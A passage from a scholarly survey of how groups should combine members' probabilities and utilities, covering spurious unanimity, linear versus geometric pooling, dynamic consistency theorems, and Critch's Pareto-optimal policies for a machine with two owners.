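The third premise bars Mongin's observer from using a principle to settle conflicts among the members' reasons. A group that averages its members' probabilities and utilities uses such a principle. Mongin's argument therefore removes the objection that separate pooling overrules unanimous preferences, but it gives a group no reason to adopt separate pooling.

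### Conflicting reasons without uncertainty

Mongin thought that the problem extended beyond disagreements about probability. In a second version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. The people he calls cynics want the traditions destroyed but don't want the poor to be more comfortable, because they think the poor will then demand more political power. The sentimentalists want the poor to be comfortable but would be sorry to lose the traditions. Each camp cares more about the result it likes, so both support the bridge. Mongin again concluded that their agreement doesn't bind the observer.

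None of the impossibility theorems applies here. Suppose the cynics value the end of the traditions at +3 and the comfort of the poor at −1, and the sentimentalists have the reverse values. Each camp then values the bridge at +2. If the group averages the two camps' values for each result, it values each result at +1 and the bridge at +2, so it builds the bridge. Averaging can't reverse the members' unanimous preference here because the calculation only adds values. The conflict in the duel arose from multiplying values by disputed probabilities.

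Mongin's argument also seems to prove too much in this version. In a house sale, the seller likes receiving the money and dislikes giving up the house, while the buyer likes getting the house and dislikes paying. Their reasons conflict in the same way as those of the cynics and the sentimentalists, but few people would call their agreement spurious. Mongin could answer that the sale is justified because it makes both people better off, appealing to the welfare principle he distinguished from the Pareto condition. He can give that answer whenever people know what they are getting, but not for the first bridge, because the two camps' expectations can't both be right.

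### A theorem about agreed odds

Mongin suggested a compromise that keeps the Pareto condition for cases where the members rank both the relevant probabilities and the relevant utilities the same way. Gilboa and colleagues proposed a condition that applies when members agree about the probabilities, even if their utilities differ. It would require a group to respect the agreement between the cynics and the sentimentalists, who have no factual dispute, but not the agreement between the two camps in the first version.

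Their theorem assumes that the group and each of its members rank options by expected utility. Everyone's utility function is bounded and not constant, and everyone's probabilities are *nonatomic*, meaning that any event with positive probability can be divided into less probable ones. The probabilities must also be countably additive, a technical requirement about infinite collections of events. An option is a *lottery* if all the members agree on how likely it is to produce each possible set of outcomes. Under the restricted Pareto condition, if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be too.

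According to the theorem, this condition holds if and only if

- the group's probabilities are a linear combination of the members' probabilities, and
- the group's utilities are a linear combination of the members' utilities.

A linear combination is a weighted sum. The weights on probabilities must sum to one, because everyone assigns probability one to the event that some outcome occurs.

The result about utilities is close to Harsanyi's. The result about probabilities is more surprising, because the condition covers only options whose odds the members agree on, yet it determines how the group must treat events whose odds they dispute.

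The proof starts with an event to which every member gives a probability of one half. One bet pays a good prize if the event happens and a bad one otherwise, and a second bet does the reverse. Both bets are lotteries, and every member is indifferent between them. The group must therefore be indifferent too, which means that it also gives the event a probability of one half.

Next, suppose that a hydrologist gives a flood a probability of 0.2 and a resident gives it 0.6, and that each gives the same figure to the failure of a dam. The group must then consider the two events equally likely. Imagine a fair coin that is independent of both events. Heads gives a bet that the flood will happen, and tails gives a bet that the dam will hold. The hydrologist's chance of winning is half of 0.2 plus half of 0.8, which is 0.5. The resident's is half of 0.6 plus half of 0.4, which is also 0.5. By the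 first step, the group must put the chance at 0.5 too. If it gave the flood 0.3 and the dam failure 0.4, it would get half of 0.3 plus half of 0.6, or 0.45. The proof doesn't need an actual coin, because a theorem of Lyapunov's guarantees that some event can replace it for all the members and the group at once.

So the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for it. The same mixing argument shows that if every member's probability for one event lies the same fraction of the way between their probabilities for two others, such as halfway, the group's probability must lie there too. A function with this property that gives impossible events zero must be a weighted sum of the members' probabilities.

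For utilities, Lyapunov's theorem guarantees that, for any chosen set of probabilities, the possible states can be divided into events to which every member assigns those probabilities. The members therefore agree on the odds of lotteries based on these events, and Harsanyi's theorem applies to those lotteries.

The theorem does not fix the weights. It allows a hydrologist to have all the weight on probabilities while the residents share the weight on utilities, the division of labor that the full Pareto condition ruled out. It also allows one person to have all the weight on both, and even allows negative weights. Gilboa and his co-authors note that stronger conditions, which also cover strict preferences, can make every weight positive and so exclude dictators. The theorem concerns a single profile, so it doesn't determine whether the weights should stay the same when the members change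 their minds.

Gilboa and his co-authors had a political reason to want a result like this. If no group could combine its members' views, a party that had won a narrow majority might feel excused from trying to represent everyone else. They argue that the impossibility theorems don't excuse this, because the theorems depend on a condition nobody should accept.

One practical difficulty is that the members must agree exactly about the odds. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) also weakens the Pareto condition, but uses events whose probabilities everyone almost agrees on.

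Another difficulty is that people can agree on the odds of an outcome for conflicting reasons. Mongin and Pivato give an example with three states, to which two people, A and B, initially give probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. A then learns privately that the actual state is not the third, and B that it is not the first. They are considering two options.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected utility for A and for B |
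|---|---|---|---|---|
| What A believes after the private news | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 | |
| What B believes after the private news | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 | |
| Utility of option g to both | 100 | 0 | 100 | 96 |
| Utility of option h to both | 0 | 100 | 0 | 4 |

A and B have the same utilities, and both think g has a 96 percent chance of paying 100. Both options are therefore lotteries, and a version of the restricted condition that covers strict preferences requires the group to choose g. But the second state is the only one that neither A nor B has ruled out. An observer who knows how they formed their opinions can therefore work out that it is the actual state, so the group should choose h.

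The agreement on g is a kind of spurious unanimity, because A expects g to pay in a state that B knows is not the actual one, and B expects it to pay in a state that A has excluded. Their disagreement about the states, unlike the one about the bridge, would end as soon as they shared what they know. The example is therefore a better argument for letting members talk before anyone pools their views than for ignoring what they agree on afterward. It also counts against averaging their probabilities, since the average still gives the second state only 4 percent.

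### Unanimity about outcomes only

The economist Peter Hammond and other members of what Mongin calls the *ex post school* go further and apply the Pareto condition only to final outcomes. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the group must prefer it too, but agreement about an uncertain option does not by itself bind the group. The group builds its utilities from the members' utilities, adopts some probabilities, and ranks options by expected utility, so it is free to call off the duel.

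Mongin and Pivato describe the usual argument for this view, which resembles Metschl's case for treating facts and values differently. An observer has to take people's values as given but can dispute their beliefs by pointing to evidence, whereas the ex ante condition gives people the same authority over both. Hammond also defended this view on the grounds that a group should be willing to carry out its plans as events unfold, and he connected this argument with the axioms of expected utility.

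The school doesn't explain where the group's probabilities should come from. Mongin found this uninformative, and it is a gap for a committee that needs a probability. But it also lets the school avoid the mistake in the three-state example, because an ex post observer can use what A and B believe as evidence, infer that the second state is the actual one, and reject the option they both recommend.

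Ex post groups can also overrule people who have no disagreement. Suppose two people can each have a utility of 4 for certain, or toss a fair coin that gives them both 9 on heads and 0 on tails. Each expects 4.5 from the toss and prefers it. A group that wants to discourage inequality might value an outcome by adding the square roots of the members' utilities. The certain option is then worth 2 + 2 = 4, and the toss is worth half of 3 + 3, or 3, so the group refuses the toss. *Assessing risky social situations* calls violations of this kind extreme and hard to justify, because they occur even when everyone fares equally well in every possible outcome. A group that adds up utilities without transforming them avoids the problem, so the objection applies only to some ex post rules.

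### Whether any outcome is final

A more general objection is that the outcomes in a decision problem are not final. What people think of "the bridge is built", for example, depends on what they expect to follow. If outcomes are themselves uncertain prospects, it seems arbitrary to respect unanimity about outcomes and ignore it about prospects. Mongin considered this objection powerful and attributed it to the philosopher John Broome, among others.

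Hild, Jeffrey and Risse showed in *Flipping and ex post aggregation* (2003) that the choice of description can reverse the group's decision. They give an example in a chapter of *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008), edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark. Alice and Bob must order the same courses at dinner, and the menu offers "dessert" without saying what it is. Alice values dessert at 8, Bob values it at 4, and both value having none at 0. Their utilities for dessert add up to 12, so the group orders it.

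Then the two consider what the dessert might be. The group averages their probabilities and adds their utilities.

| Dessert | Alice's probability | Bob's probability | Group's probability | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Group's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | −16 | 16 | 0 |
| Pie | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 16 | −32 | −16 |

With these figures, Alice's expected utility from dessert is still 8 and Bob's is still 4. But the group's is now half of 0 plus half of −16, or −8, so the group refuses dessert.

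If they go on to distinguish the flavors of ice cream, the group changes its decision again.

| Dessert | Alice's probability | Bob's probability | Group's probability | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Group's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate ice cream | 1/8 | 1/2 | 5/16 | 68 | −136 | −68 |
| Vanilla ice cream | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/16 | −100 | 320 | 220 |
| Pie | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 16 | −32 | −16 |

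Alice and Bob still value dessert at 8 and 4, and the group again values it at 12. Hild and his co-authors show that adding more detail can keep reversing the group's preference indefinitely. Throughout, nobody learns anything about the dessert, and neither person's preference changes.

Hild, in *Stable Aggregation of Preferences*, found that any ex post rule that respects unanimity about outcomes, not just averaging, is unstable in this way. Adding the members' expected utilities avoids the instability, since Alice's 8 and Bob's 4 come to 12 at every level of detail.

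The restricted condition of Gilboa and his co-authors also depends on how the outcomes are described. If the only outcomes are "dessert" and "no dessert", Alice and Bob agree that ordering dessert will certainly produce it. Ordering then counts as a lottery, and a version of the condition for strict preferences requires the group to order dessert. If the outcomes are instead "ice cream", "pie" and "no dessert", Alice and Bob disagree about the odds, and the condition no longer applies.

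Supporters of ex post pooling can reply that the short descriptions left out a disagreement. Both people liked "dessert" only because they expected different desserts and had opposite tastes. On this view, only a complete description, which specifies everything anyone cares about, gives the right answer, and the earlier answers were approximations. Hild and colleagues accept that the flipping would stop at such a description, but they say no human could provide one.

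But a group can stop short of a complete description once its members agree on the odds of whatever might follow each outcome. If Alice and Bob had agreed on the chance that any ice cream would be chocolate, listing the flavors separately would not have changed the group's total, whatever they thought of each flavor. More detail can change the total only when members disagree about both what will follow an outcome and how good it would be.

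The reversals also can't stay large forever as the description gets finer, provided two conditions hold. The members' utilities must stay within fixed limits, and the members must agree about which events have zero probability, including events that take infinitely many details to specify. A standard convergence theorem then implies that the group's total approaches a single value. In the dessert example, the reversals depend on finer descriptions revealing larger stakes. Bob's utilities are 16 and −32 when the choice is between ice cream and pie, but −136 and 320 for the two flavors.

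These replies show that the ex post view is coherent, but a committee can't tell from them whether its own description is fine enough. If it stops refining the description too early, it may act on a result that one more distinction would reverse. Mongin and Pivato conclude that if the ex ante condition prevails despite its faults, it will be because there is no genuine ex post alternative.

### The charge of paternalism

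The people of L are adults who want a bridge. An official who refuses to count their agreement because their reasons conflict seems to be replacing their judgment with the official's own. Defenders of this first view can point out that societies already override people's judgment. Mongin quotes the economist Paul Samuelson, who observed in 1947 that the law doesn't let even sane adults eat and drink whatever they think best. But this shows only that paternalism is common, which doesn't justify it.

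A better answer is that refusing to endorse a choice is different from preventing it. If the citizens of L voted for the bridge and paid for it, democratic sovereignty would make the decision legitimate. Mongin allows that spurious agreement is probably a problem for democratic sovereignty too, but not serious enough to call it into question. The international organization is different because it is deciding how to use its own funds and must have its own reasons.

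Whether a choice affects other people also matters. When Alice and Bob expect either ice cream or pie, Alice thinks Bob will probably get the pie he hates. By her probabilities, dessert is worth −20 to him, which outweighs her gain of 8. By Bob's probabilities, it is worth −8 to her, which outweighs his gain of 4. If each cared as much about the other as about themselves, both would turn dessert down, and no outsider would have to overrule them.

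But Alice and Bob may each be content to let the other take the risk. No one outside the pair then has money or an endorsement at stake. If their procedure rules out a dessert they both want, both have a motive to ignore it. Telling them that their reasons conflict may not change their minds, since each already thinks the other is wrong about what the waiter will bring.

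## How the group's probabilities should be formed

A group that is free to ignore spurious agreement still needs probabilities of its own. Under the 2004 theorem of Gilboa and his co-authors, these are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities. If none of the weights is negative, the sum is a weighted average, or *linear pool*. The main alternative is the *geometric pool*, which raises each member's probability for a state to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the products so that they sum to one across the states. For two people with equal weights, the value for each state before rescaling is the square root of the product of their probabilities.

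The choice depends on why the members disagree. If they have seen different evidence, the group needs a probability that reflects all of it. If they have seen the same evidence but started from different *prior* probabilities, they have no further evidence to combine, and the group needs a compromise.

### Two reports of 0.1

Mongin used an urn example to show how badly averaging can fail when people have different evidence. The urn holds many black balls and a few white ones, say 10 percent. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back. An observer who knows the proportions but sees neither ball asks each person how likely it is that the two of them drew an even number of white balls in total (none or two).

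A person who drew white answers 0.1, because the number is even only if the other person drew white too. A person who drew black answers 0.9. The observer can therefore work out each person's draw from their answer.

| Answers | Balls drawn | Correct probability of an even number | Linear pool with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | Two black | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | One of each | 0 | 0.5 |
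| 0.1 and 0.1 | Two white | 1 | 0.1 |

When both people answer 0.1, an even number is certain, but every weighted average of their answers is 0.1. The geometric pool is also 0.1.

The urn example also undermines Mongin's compromise, which keeps the Pareto condition only where members agree on both the relevant probabilities and the relevant utilities. Two people who have both drawn white would rather bet against an even number than on one, and if they like the same prize, they agree on the probabilities and the utilities too. The compromise then requires the group to bet against an even number, although the observer knows that this bet will lose.

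A disease affects 1 percent of people. Two doctors give a patient different tests for it, and both come back positive. Each result is 11 times as likely if the patient is ill, and the tests err independently. Each doctor, knowing of only one test, moves from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 11 to 99, a probability of 0.1. Together the tests give odds of 121 to 99, a probability of 0.55. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, write that people fail to recognize how strong two weak signs of a rare event are together, and that common ways of combining opinions give very different results from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

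If the doctors had both read the same test result, 0.1 would have been correct. Two reports of 0.1 can therefore justify a probability of 0.1, 0.55 or 1, depending on how the doctors arrived at them, so no formula that uses only the reports can get all three cases right.

### What changes when the members talk

Suppose the two people at the urn hear each other's answers. Each learns that the other also drew white and raises their probability from 0.1 to 1. Any average of their new answers is 1, and hearing those answers doesn't change either person's probability again.

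One exchange is enough here, but Mongin conjectured that for any fixed number of exchanges there is a more complicated case in which the observer should still reject what the members agree on. He connected this with a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. If two people started with the same prior and their current probabilities are *common knowledge*, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows both probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

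People can assign equal probabilities without having combined their evidence. If half the balls in the urn were white, each person would answer 0.5 whichever color they drew. They would agree from the start without learning anything about each other's draws, even though the two draws together would settle the question. It is therefore better for members to exchange their evidence than only their probabilities.

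Aumann's theorem also helps identify the disagreements that talking can't remove. If two people update correctly and still differ once their probabilities are common knowledge, they must have started from different priors. Harsanyi thought rational people with the same information would never have different priors. Anyone who disagrees with him needs a way to compromise between priors.

### Complementary ignorance

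Members can't always talk before the group decides. Mongin and Pivato call it *complementary ignorance* when people agree only because each lacks information that another has. In their three-state example, two people confidently recommend the wrong option for this reason.

In a race between two favorites and an outsider, A might know that one favorite is lame and can't win, and B might know the same about the other. Together they know enough to be certain that the outsider will win, but the linear pool gives it a probability of only 4 percent.

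The geometric pool gives the correct answer. Because it multiplies probabilities, it gives zero to any horse that either person has ruled out, which leaves only the outsider. It also solves the urn problem if both people report a probability for each of the four possible combinations of draws. A person who drew white gives zero to the two combinations in which they drew black, so if both drew white, only the combination of two white balls remains. The linear pool of these fuller reports still gives an even number a probability of 0.1.

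But a group with reports this detailed hardly needs a formula. Pivato and Tchouante point out in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that what people have ruled out reveals their private information, so a planner who knows their beliefs this well can combine the information directly. In one of their examples, the planner has private information too, and the planner and both members give an event a probability of three quarters, although any two of them could rule it out by sharing what they know.

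The geometric pool also works well only if members have good reasons for ruling outcomes out. If A has any weight and overconfidently gives a healthy horse zero probability of winning, the group must also give it zero, however much B knows about the horse.

### New evidence and the order of pooling

Suppose two people have the same evidence but different priors. One gives an event a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2. They then both see new evidence that is four times as likely if the event occurs as if it doesn't. The group can either pool their old probabilities and update the result, or pool their new probabilities after each person has updated.

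| | Before the evidence | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Second person | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Linear pool, averaged first and then updated | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Linear pool, averaged again after each person updates | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Geometric pool, in either order | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The order of pooling and updating makes no difference to the geometric pool, because the evidence multiplies the group's odds by the same factor as each person's. Here the evidence multiplies each person's odds by four, from 4 to 16 for the first person and from 1/4 to 1 for the second. The group's odds are the square root of the product of theirs, so they also rise fourfold, from 1 to 4. The group's odds would also rise fourfold with unequal weights, as long as the weights sum to one.

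For the linear pool, the order of averaging and updating matters because the two people gave the evidence different probabilities. Suppose the evidence had an 80 percent chance of appearing if the event was true and a 20 percent chance if it was false. The first person then gave the evidence a probability of 0.68, and the second gave it 0.32. Updating the average by Bayes' rule is equivalent to averaging the two people's updated probabilities with weights of 0.68 and 0.32, which gives 0.80. The first person gets more weight for having predicted the evidence better. Averaging the updated probabilities with equal weights leaves out this adjustment and gives 0.72.

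A group that averages its members' probabilities again whenever new evidence arrives can accept bets that guarantee a loss. Before the evidence, a bookmaker sells the group a ticket for 80 cents that pays a dollar if the event is true, with a refund if the evidence doesn't appear. The group also bets 4 cents at even money that the evidence will appear. Both deals are fair by the group's averaged probabilities. If the evidence appears, the group wins 4 cents on the bet, but it averages again and now values the ticket at 72 cents. It will sell the ticket back at that price, losing 8 cents on it and 4 cents overall. If the evidence doesn't appear, the group gets its refund but loses the 4-cent bet.

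Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows the same inconsistency in a new version of the duel. The second man may have a better weapon, and would then win. He doesn't mind dying, so he values losing at 0 and winning at 1, while the first man still values losing at −5 and winning at 1. Both then learn that the second man does not have a better weapon. The probabilities below are for the first man being stronger, the second man being stronger, and the second man having the better weapon.

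| | Probabilities before the news | Expected utility of the duel | Probabilities after the news | Expected utility of the duel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | 0.85, 0.05, 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.94, 0.06, 0 | +0.67 |
| Second man | 0.15, 0.15, 0.70 | +0.85 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | +0.50 |
| Linear pool, averaged again | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | −0.75 | 0.72, 0.28, 0 | −0.19 |
| Linear pool, updated | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | −0.75 | 0.83, 0.17, 0 | +0.08 |
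| Geometric pool, in either order | 0.50, 0.12, 0.37 | −0.74 | 0.80, 0.20, 0 | +0.01 |

At first, every version of the group opposes the duel. A group that uses the linear pool plans to fight if it learns that there is no better weapon. But if it averages the men's beliefs again after the news, it abandons the plan, even though it has learned only what the plan allowed for. Dietrich adds that anyone who can delay information could manipulate such a group.

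### Dietrich's theorem

Dietrich asks which rules make a group rational both at a single time and as it learns. He assumes that the group and its members always rank options by expected utility, and that there is always at least one state that no member has ruled out. The rule must also meet three conditions.

- *Dynamic rationality*: when everyone learns the same fact, the group's new preferences are its old ones updated by Bayes' rule.
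- *Minimal Pareto*: if all the members have the same probabilities for everything and are all indifferent between two options, the group is indifferent too.
- *Continuity*: very small changes in the members' preferences don't make the group's preferences jump.

In the first version of the theorem, the members' utilities are fixed, and a rule meets these conditions if and only if the group's utilities are a weighted sum of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a geometric pool of the members' probabilities. The weights on probabilities can't be negative and must sum to one. The weights on utilities can be zero or negative unless minimal Pareto also covers strict preferences. In the second version, the members' utilities can change, provided each member cares about something to which the others are indifferent. The weights may then depend on the members' utilities but not on their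 beliefs.

The main step in the proof concerns the odds between two states, s and t. If everyone learns that one of the two is the actual state, nobody's odds between them change, and by dynamic rationality the group's don't either. The group's odds between s and t therefore can't depend on what the members think of any other state. For the group and for each member, the odds of s against a third state, r, are the odds of s against t multiplied by the odds of t against r. So the rule that turns the members' odds into the group's must turn products into products, and the only continuous rules that do so raise each member's odds to a fixed power and multiply the results. Since the group must adopt any probabilities that all its members share, the powers must sum to one.

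The theorem fails when there are exactly two states. Learning anything then means learning which state is actual, so everyone becomes certain and the linear pool also updates correctly. With only one state, the group's members can disagree only about utilities, and the theorem reduces to Harsanyi's.

The theorem rules out the linear pool only if the group must form its probabilities afresh from its members' current beliefs. A group could instead average its members' priors once and update the result by Bayes' rule, and it would never lose money to the bookmaker. Dietrich notes that letting the weights vary with the members' current preferences would not repair the linear pool, and the example of 0.8 and 0.2 suggests why. The right weights depend on how well each person predicted the evidence, which can't be determined from their current beliefs.

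### The case for averaging

Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, argues that the order of pooling and updating should sometimes matter. Alice thinks there is a 90 percent chance of no disease outbreak and a 10 percent chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain there will be a severe one. Both then learn that there is an outbreak, so Alice becomes certain that it is mild, and Bob remains certain that it is severe. Someone who hears only their new opinions, and trusts them equally, should give each possibility a probability of one half. But someone who also knows their earlier opinions has a reason to trust Alice less, because she thought an outbreak unlikely. Averaging the earlier opinions and then updating gives a mild outbreak a probability of only 9 percent. The geometric pool is undefined here, because each possibility has zero probability for either Alice or Bob.

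Yang therefore applies the requirement that the order not matter only to cases where the members agree about the probability of every state that the evidence rules out. In those cases they considered the evidence equally likely, so it gives no reason to trust one member more than another. Yang combines this with two unanimity conditions and Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which says that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on the states in which they have the same result. Together these conditions lead to the linear pool. If the order must never matter, the unanimity conditions leave only rules under which the decision maker always adopts one member's probabilities.

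The geometric pool avoids that dictatorship by violating one of Yang's unanimity conditions, even when everyone has the same values. Suppose two business partners care only about profit, and both assign probability 0.5 to no rival entering their market. If a rival does enter, it will be either French or Japanese. The first partner assigns 0.4 to a French rival and 0.1 to a Japanese one, and the second reverses these numbers. The geometric pool raises the probability of no rival to about 0.56. The firm would therefore pay 53 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if no rival enters, although both partners would refuse it at that price.

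If the partners had listed only "rival" and "no rival", the geometric pool would have been 0.5. The geometric pool therefore depends on how finely the group describes the states, while the linear pool does not. Dietrich accepts that this is the main argument for averaging. He replies that an ideally rational group would use one complete list of states, and that in practice people's own probabilities shift when the possibilities are described more finely, so averages shift too. The second point doesn't apply to the partners, who say 0.5 under either description.

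Dietrich's better defense is that two people can agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. For example, some voters may believe that leaving the European Union will harm the British economy because they think the government's advisers said so and were right, while others may believe it because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. Dietrich calls such agreement indirectly spurious, so he makes unanimity binding only when members agree about everything. The voters' conflicting reasons may be a good reason not to defer to them, but the partners' disagreement about which rival might enter gives them no reason to become more confident that none will.

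*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) gives a theorem for the opposing view. Like Dietrich's, it concerns rules that apply to every profile, and it requires at least three members and four outcomes. The result depends mainly on two of its six conditions.

The first condition is *restricted monotonicity*. Suppose a group is indifferent between two options and one member is indifferent about everything. That member then forms preferences and comes to prefer the first option. If the member's new probabilities imply the same odds as the group's old ones for each outcome of each option, the group must now prefer the first option too. The second condition is *independence of redundant acts*. Suppose that for every option outside a set, there is one inside it that all the members consider equally good. The group's ranking within the set must then not depend on what members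 think of the options outside it.

The other four conditions are that the group is indifferent if everyone is, that nobody can impose their beliefs, that small changes don't cause jumps, and that the rule treats members alike. The only rule that meets all six conditions gives equal weight to the beliefs of every member who isn't indifferent about everything. It rescales each of those members' utilities to run from 0 to 1 and adds up the results. This settles the weights, which the 2004 theorem left open.

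Brandl's conditions don't involve learning, so they don't address the inconsistency that Dietrich found. But they imply the restricted Pareto condition of the 2004 theorem, which applies whenever members agree about the odds of the relevant options. Dietrich conjectures that any reasonable rule that satisfies both this condition and dynamic rationality must have a belief dictator. If he is right, a group that forms its beliefs afresh each time must choose between respecting agreement about particular odds and keeping to its plans as it learns.

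### Whether one theorem should settle both questions

In *Belief Aggregation Under Costly Information*, Mudekereza (2026) lists work by Brandl, by Dietrich, and by Billot and Qu (2021) among the approaches that weaken the Pareto condition but still determine the group's beliefs and utilities together. Pivato and Tchouante object that what the group should believe is a question about evidence, while how it should weigh its members' interests is a question of ethics, so they see no reason to settle both with one theorem.

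Pivato and Tchouante's alternative uses events whose probabilities people almost agree on, whatever else they believe. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, such as the exact position where a spinning pointer stops. People may disagree widely about the first decimal digit, but if each person's probabilities are spread smoothly over the range, they will all give the hundredth digit very nearly a one in ten chance of being a 7. The alternative applies the Pareto condition only to bets on digits further and further along. Given some technical assumptions, and at least one pair of lotteries that everyone ranks the same way, they prove that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities with no negative weights. The result doesn't restrict the group's probabilities, because the members' differences in belief have almost no effect on these bets. Complementary ignorance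 doesn't arise either, since private news about where the pointer stopped would still leave the possible values of each distant digit almost equally likely.

Pivato's *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence* applies the Pareto condition only to preferences that remain stable in the long run as people update on new information. This weaker condition also implies that the planner's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, but it does not determine the planner's beliefs.

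Pivato and Tchouante offer a separate condition for beliefs. It covers only options that share the same two possible outcomes, and only when everyone ranks those outcomes the same way. If the group and its members all follow expected utility, this condition makes the group's probabilities a linear pool and doesn't restrict its utilities. But the urn is a counterexample to this condition too, because two people who have both drawn white will agree to bet against an even number. An advantage of keeping the two conditions separate is that a group can accept the theorem about utilities and reject the one about beliefs.

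The group then needs to know how its members formed their beliefs. Mudekereza works out one answer for people who pay for information from a limited budget. Each person starts from a reference belief, and their budget limits how far they can move from it. The group keeps only the beliefs that everyone can reach. If just one belief is left, it can be a linear pool, a geometric pool or something else, depending on how the cost of moving from one belief to another is calculated.

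The observer at the urn can do better than any of these pools because the observer knows what is in the urn and how each person drew a ball. A committee seldom knows as much about how its members formed their opinions. If two doctors read the same test result but the committee assumes they ran independent tests, it will wrongly raise a probability from 0.1 to 0.55, and averaging would have been better.

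## Second view: unanimity binds, so combine beliefs and values person by person

A group needs probabilities of its own only if it uses them to rank its options. The alternative is to add up the members' own expected utilities, with a weight for each member. For a group of n people, an option f is worth

V(f) = w1 × E1[u1(f)] + … + wn × En[un(f)],

where Ei[ui(f)] is the expected utility of f to member i by that member's own beliefs. This rule suits people who think that a unanimous preference should bind the group even when the reasons behind it conflict.

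The rule meets the ex ante Pareto condition. If every member prefers A to B, A has the higher expected utility for each of them, so it also has the higher weighted total as long as no weight is negative and at least one is positive. If all the weights are positive, the rule also satisfies strong Pareto. Mongin called this a mathematically trivial resolution of the group's problem. The dispute is about whether a group should want the resulting ranking.

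### A flood with two probabilities

Suppose a farmer gives a flood a probability of 0.6, a shopkeeper gives it 0.2, and each person's expected utility has a weight of 1. Only the farmer values a new tractor, at 10, and only the shopkeeper values a new awning, also at 10. A promise to supply the tractor if there is a flood is worth 6 to the group, as if the flood had a probability of 0.6. The same promise about the awning is worth 2, as if the probability were 0.2. The group therefore treats the same flood as likely or unlikely depending on who would benefit from the promise.

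Some of the group's valuations don't match any probability. For example, a subsidy that is worth 3 to the farmer and costs the shopkeeper 2 is worth 1 to the group. If the town pays it only in a flood, which the farmer gives a probability of 0.6 and the shopkeeper 0.2, its value to the group is 0.6 × 3 − 0.2 × 2, or 1.4. This is more than the value of the certain subsidy, so no probability of a flood can account for it.

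The rule multiplies each person's utilities by that person's probabilities before adding anything up, so in general no single group probability can account for the totals. Using this rule means giving up both the separate pooling that Hylland and Zeckhauser required and the idea that the group has beliefs.

### Keeney and Nau's theorem

The rule also has a justification from decision analysis, the applied branch of decision theory, that doesn't start from unanimity. In *A theorem for Bayesian group decisions*, Keeney and Nau (2011) assume that each member ranks the options by expected utility, but not that the group does. They treat an option's expected utility to each member as one of its attributes, much as a buyer might describe a car by its price, speed and safety. They then require the group's preferences over these attributes to satisfy an independence condition. Roughly, conditions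 of this kind say that how the group ranks changes in some attributes doesn't depend on the level at which the others are fixed.

An option's value to the group is therefore a weighted average of its expected utilities to the members. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, so the group has to choose them. The theorem doesn't assume the Pareto condition, but its result is consistent with it.

Someone who follows Mongin in rejecting the authority of unanimous preferences will probably object to the first step, which treats the members' expected utilities as the only attributes that count. Two options with the same expected utility for each member must then be equally good for the group, so the group is indifferent whenever every member is, which is already a unanimity condition. The step also leaves out the reasons for each member's expectations, so the group can't treat agreement for conflicting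 reasons differently from other agreement. Keeney and Nau's theorem is more useful to a group that has already accepted this step and wants to know how to trade one member's prospects against another's.

Keeney (2013), in *Foundations for Group Decision Analysis*, reaches the same weighted sum when each member analyzes the group's options separately, so the members need not frame the decision in the same way. The group must still set the weights, which Keeney bases on comparisons between people's utilities and on each person's relative importance or power. A founder might have twice the weight of another director because the outcome matters twice as much to her or because she owns twice as many shares, and you can't tell which from the weight alone.

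### A machine with two owners

In Keeney's setting, the members choose among options once. If a group instead makes a plan that unfolds over time, the weights on its members must change as evidence comes in. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved this for a machine that two parties own jointly, such as a couple with a household robot or two nations with a powerful AI system.

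Critch models the situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard framework in which an agent acts step by step on imperfect signals about its surroundings. A *policy* specifies what the machine does after each possible history of observations and actions. The two owners, or *principals*, can disagree about what the machine will observe, what its actions will lead to and how good the results would be. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy gives both principals a higher expected utility, each by their own beliefs. If the machine can also pick between policies at random, the Pareto optimal policies are exactly the ones that maximize

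w1 × E1[U1] + w2 × E2[U2]

for some pair of weights that are not negative and sum to one. This is the person-by-person rule, applied to whole policies.

The weights in this formula are fixed, but the formula evaluates the policy before the machine has observed anything. A principal's expected utility at that point is a sum over possible histories, in which each history counts in proportion to the probability that the principal gives it. If principal 1 considers a history likely and principal 2 considers it very unlikely, what the machine would do after that history matters a great deal to principal 1's expectations and hardly at all to principal 2's. After a history h, the machine must therefore choose the action that maximizes

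w1 × P1(o | a) × E1[U1 | h, action] + w2 × P2(o | a) × E2[U2 | h, action].

Here o stands for the observations so far, a for the machine's past actions, and h for both together. P1(o | a) is the probability principal 1 would have assigned to those observations in advance, if told which actions the machine would take. E1[U1 | h, action] is principal 1's expected utility from the action after updating on the history, assuming the machine follows the policy afterward. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some pair of starting weights, it satisfies this condition at every step. Because the condition at each step depends on what the policy does later, a programmer would solve for the policy by working backward from the end.

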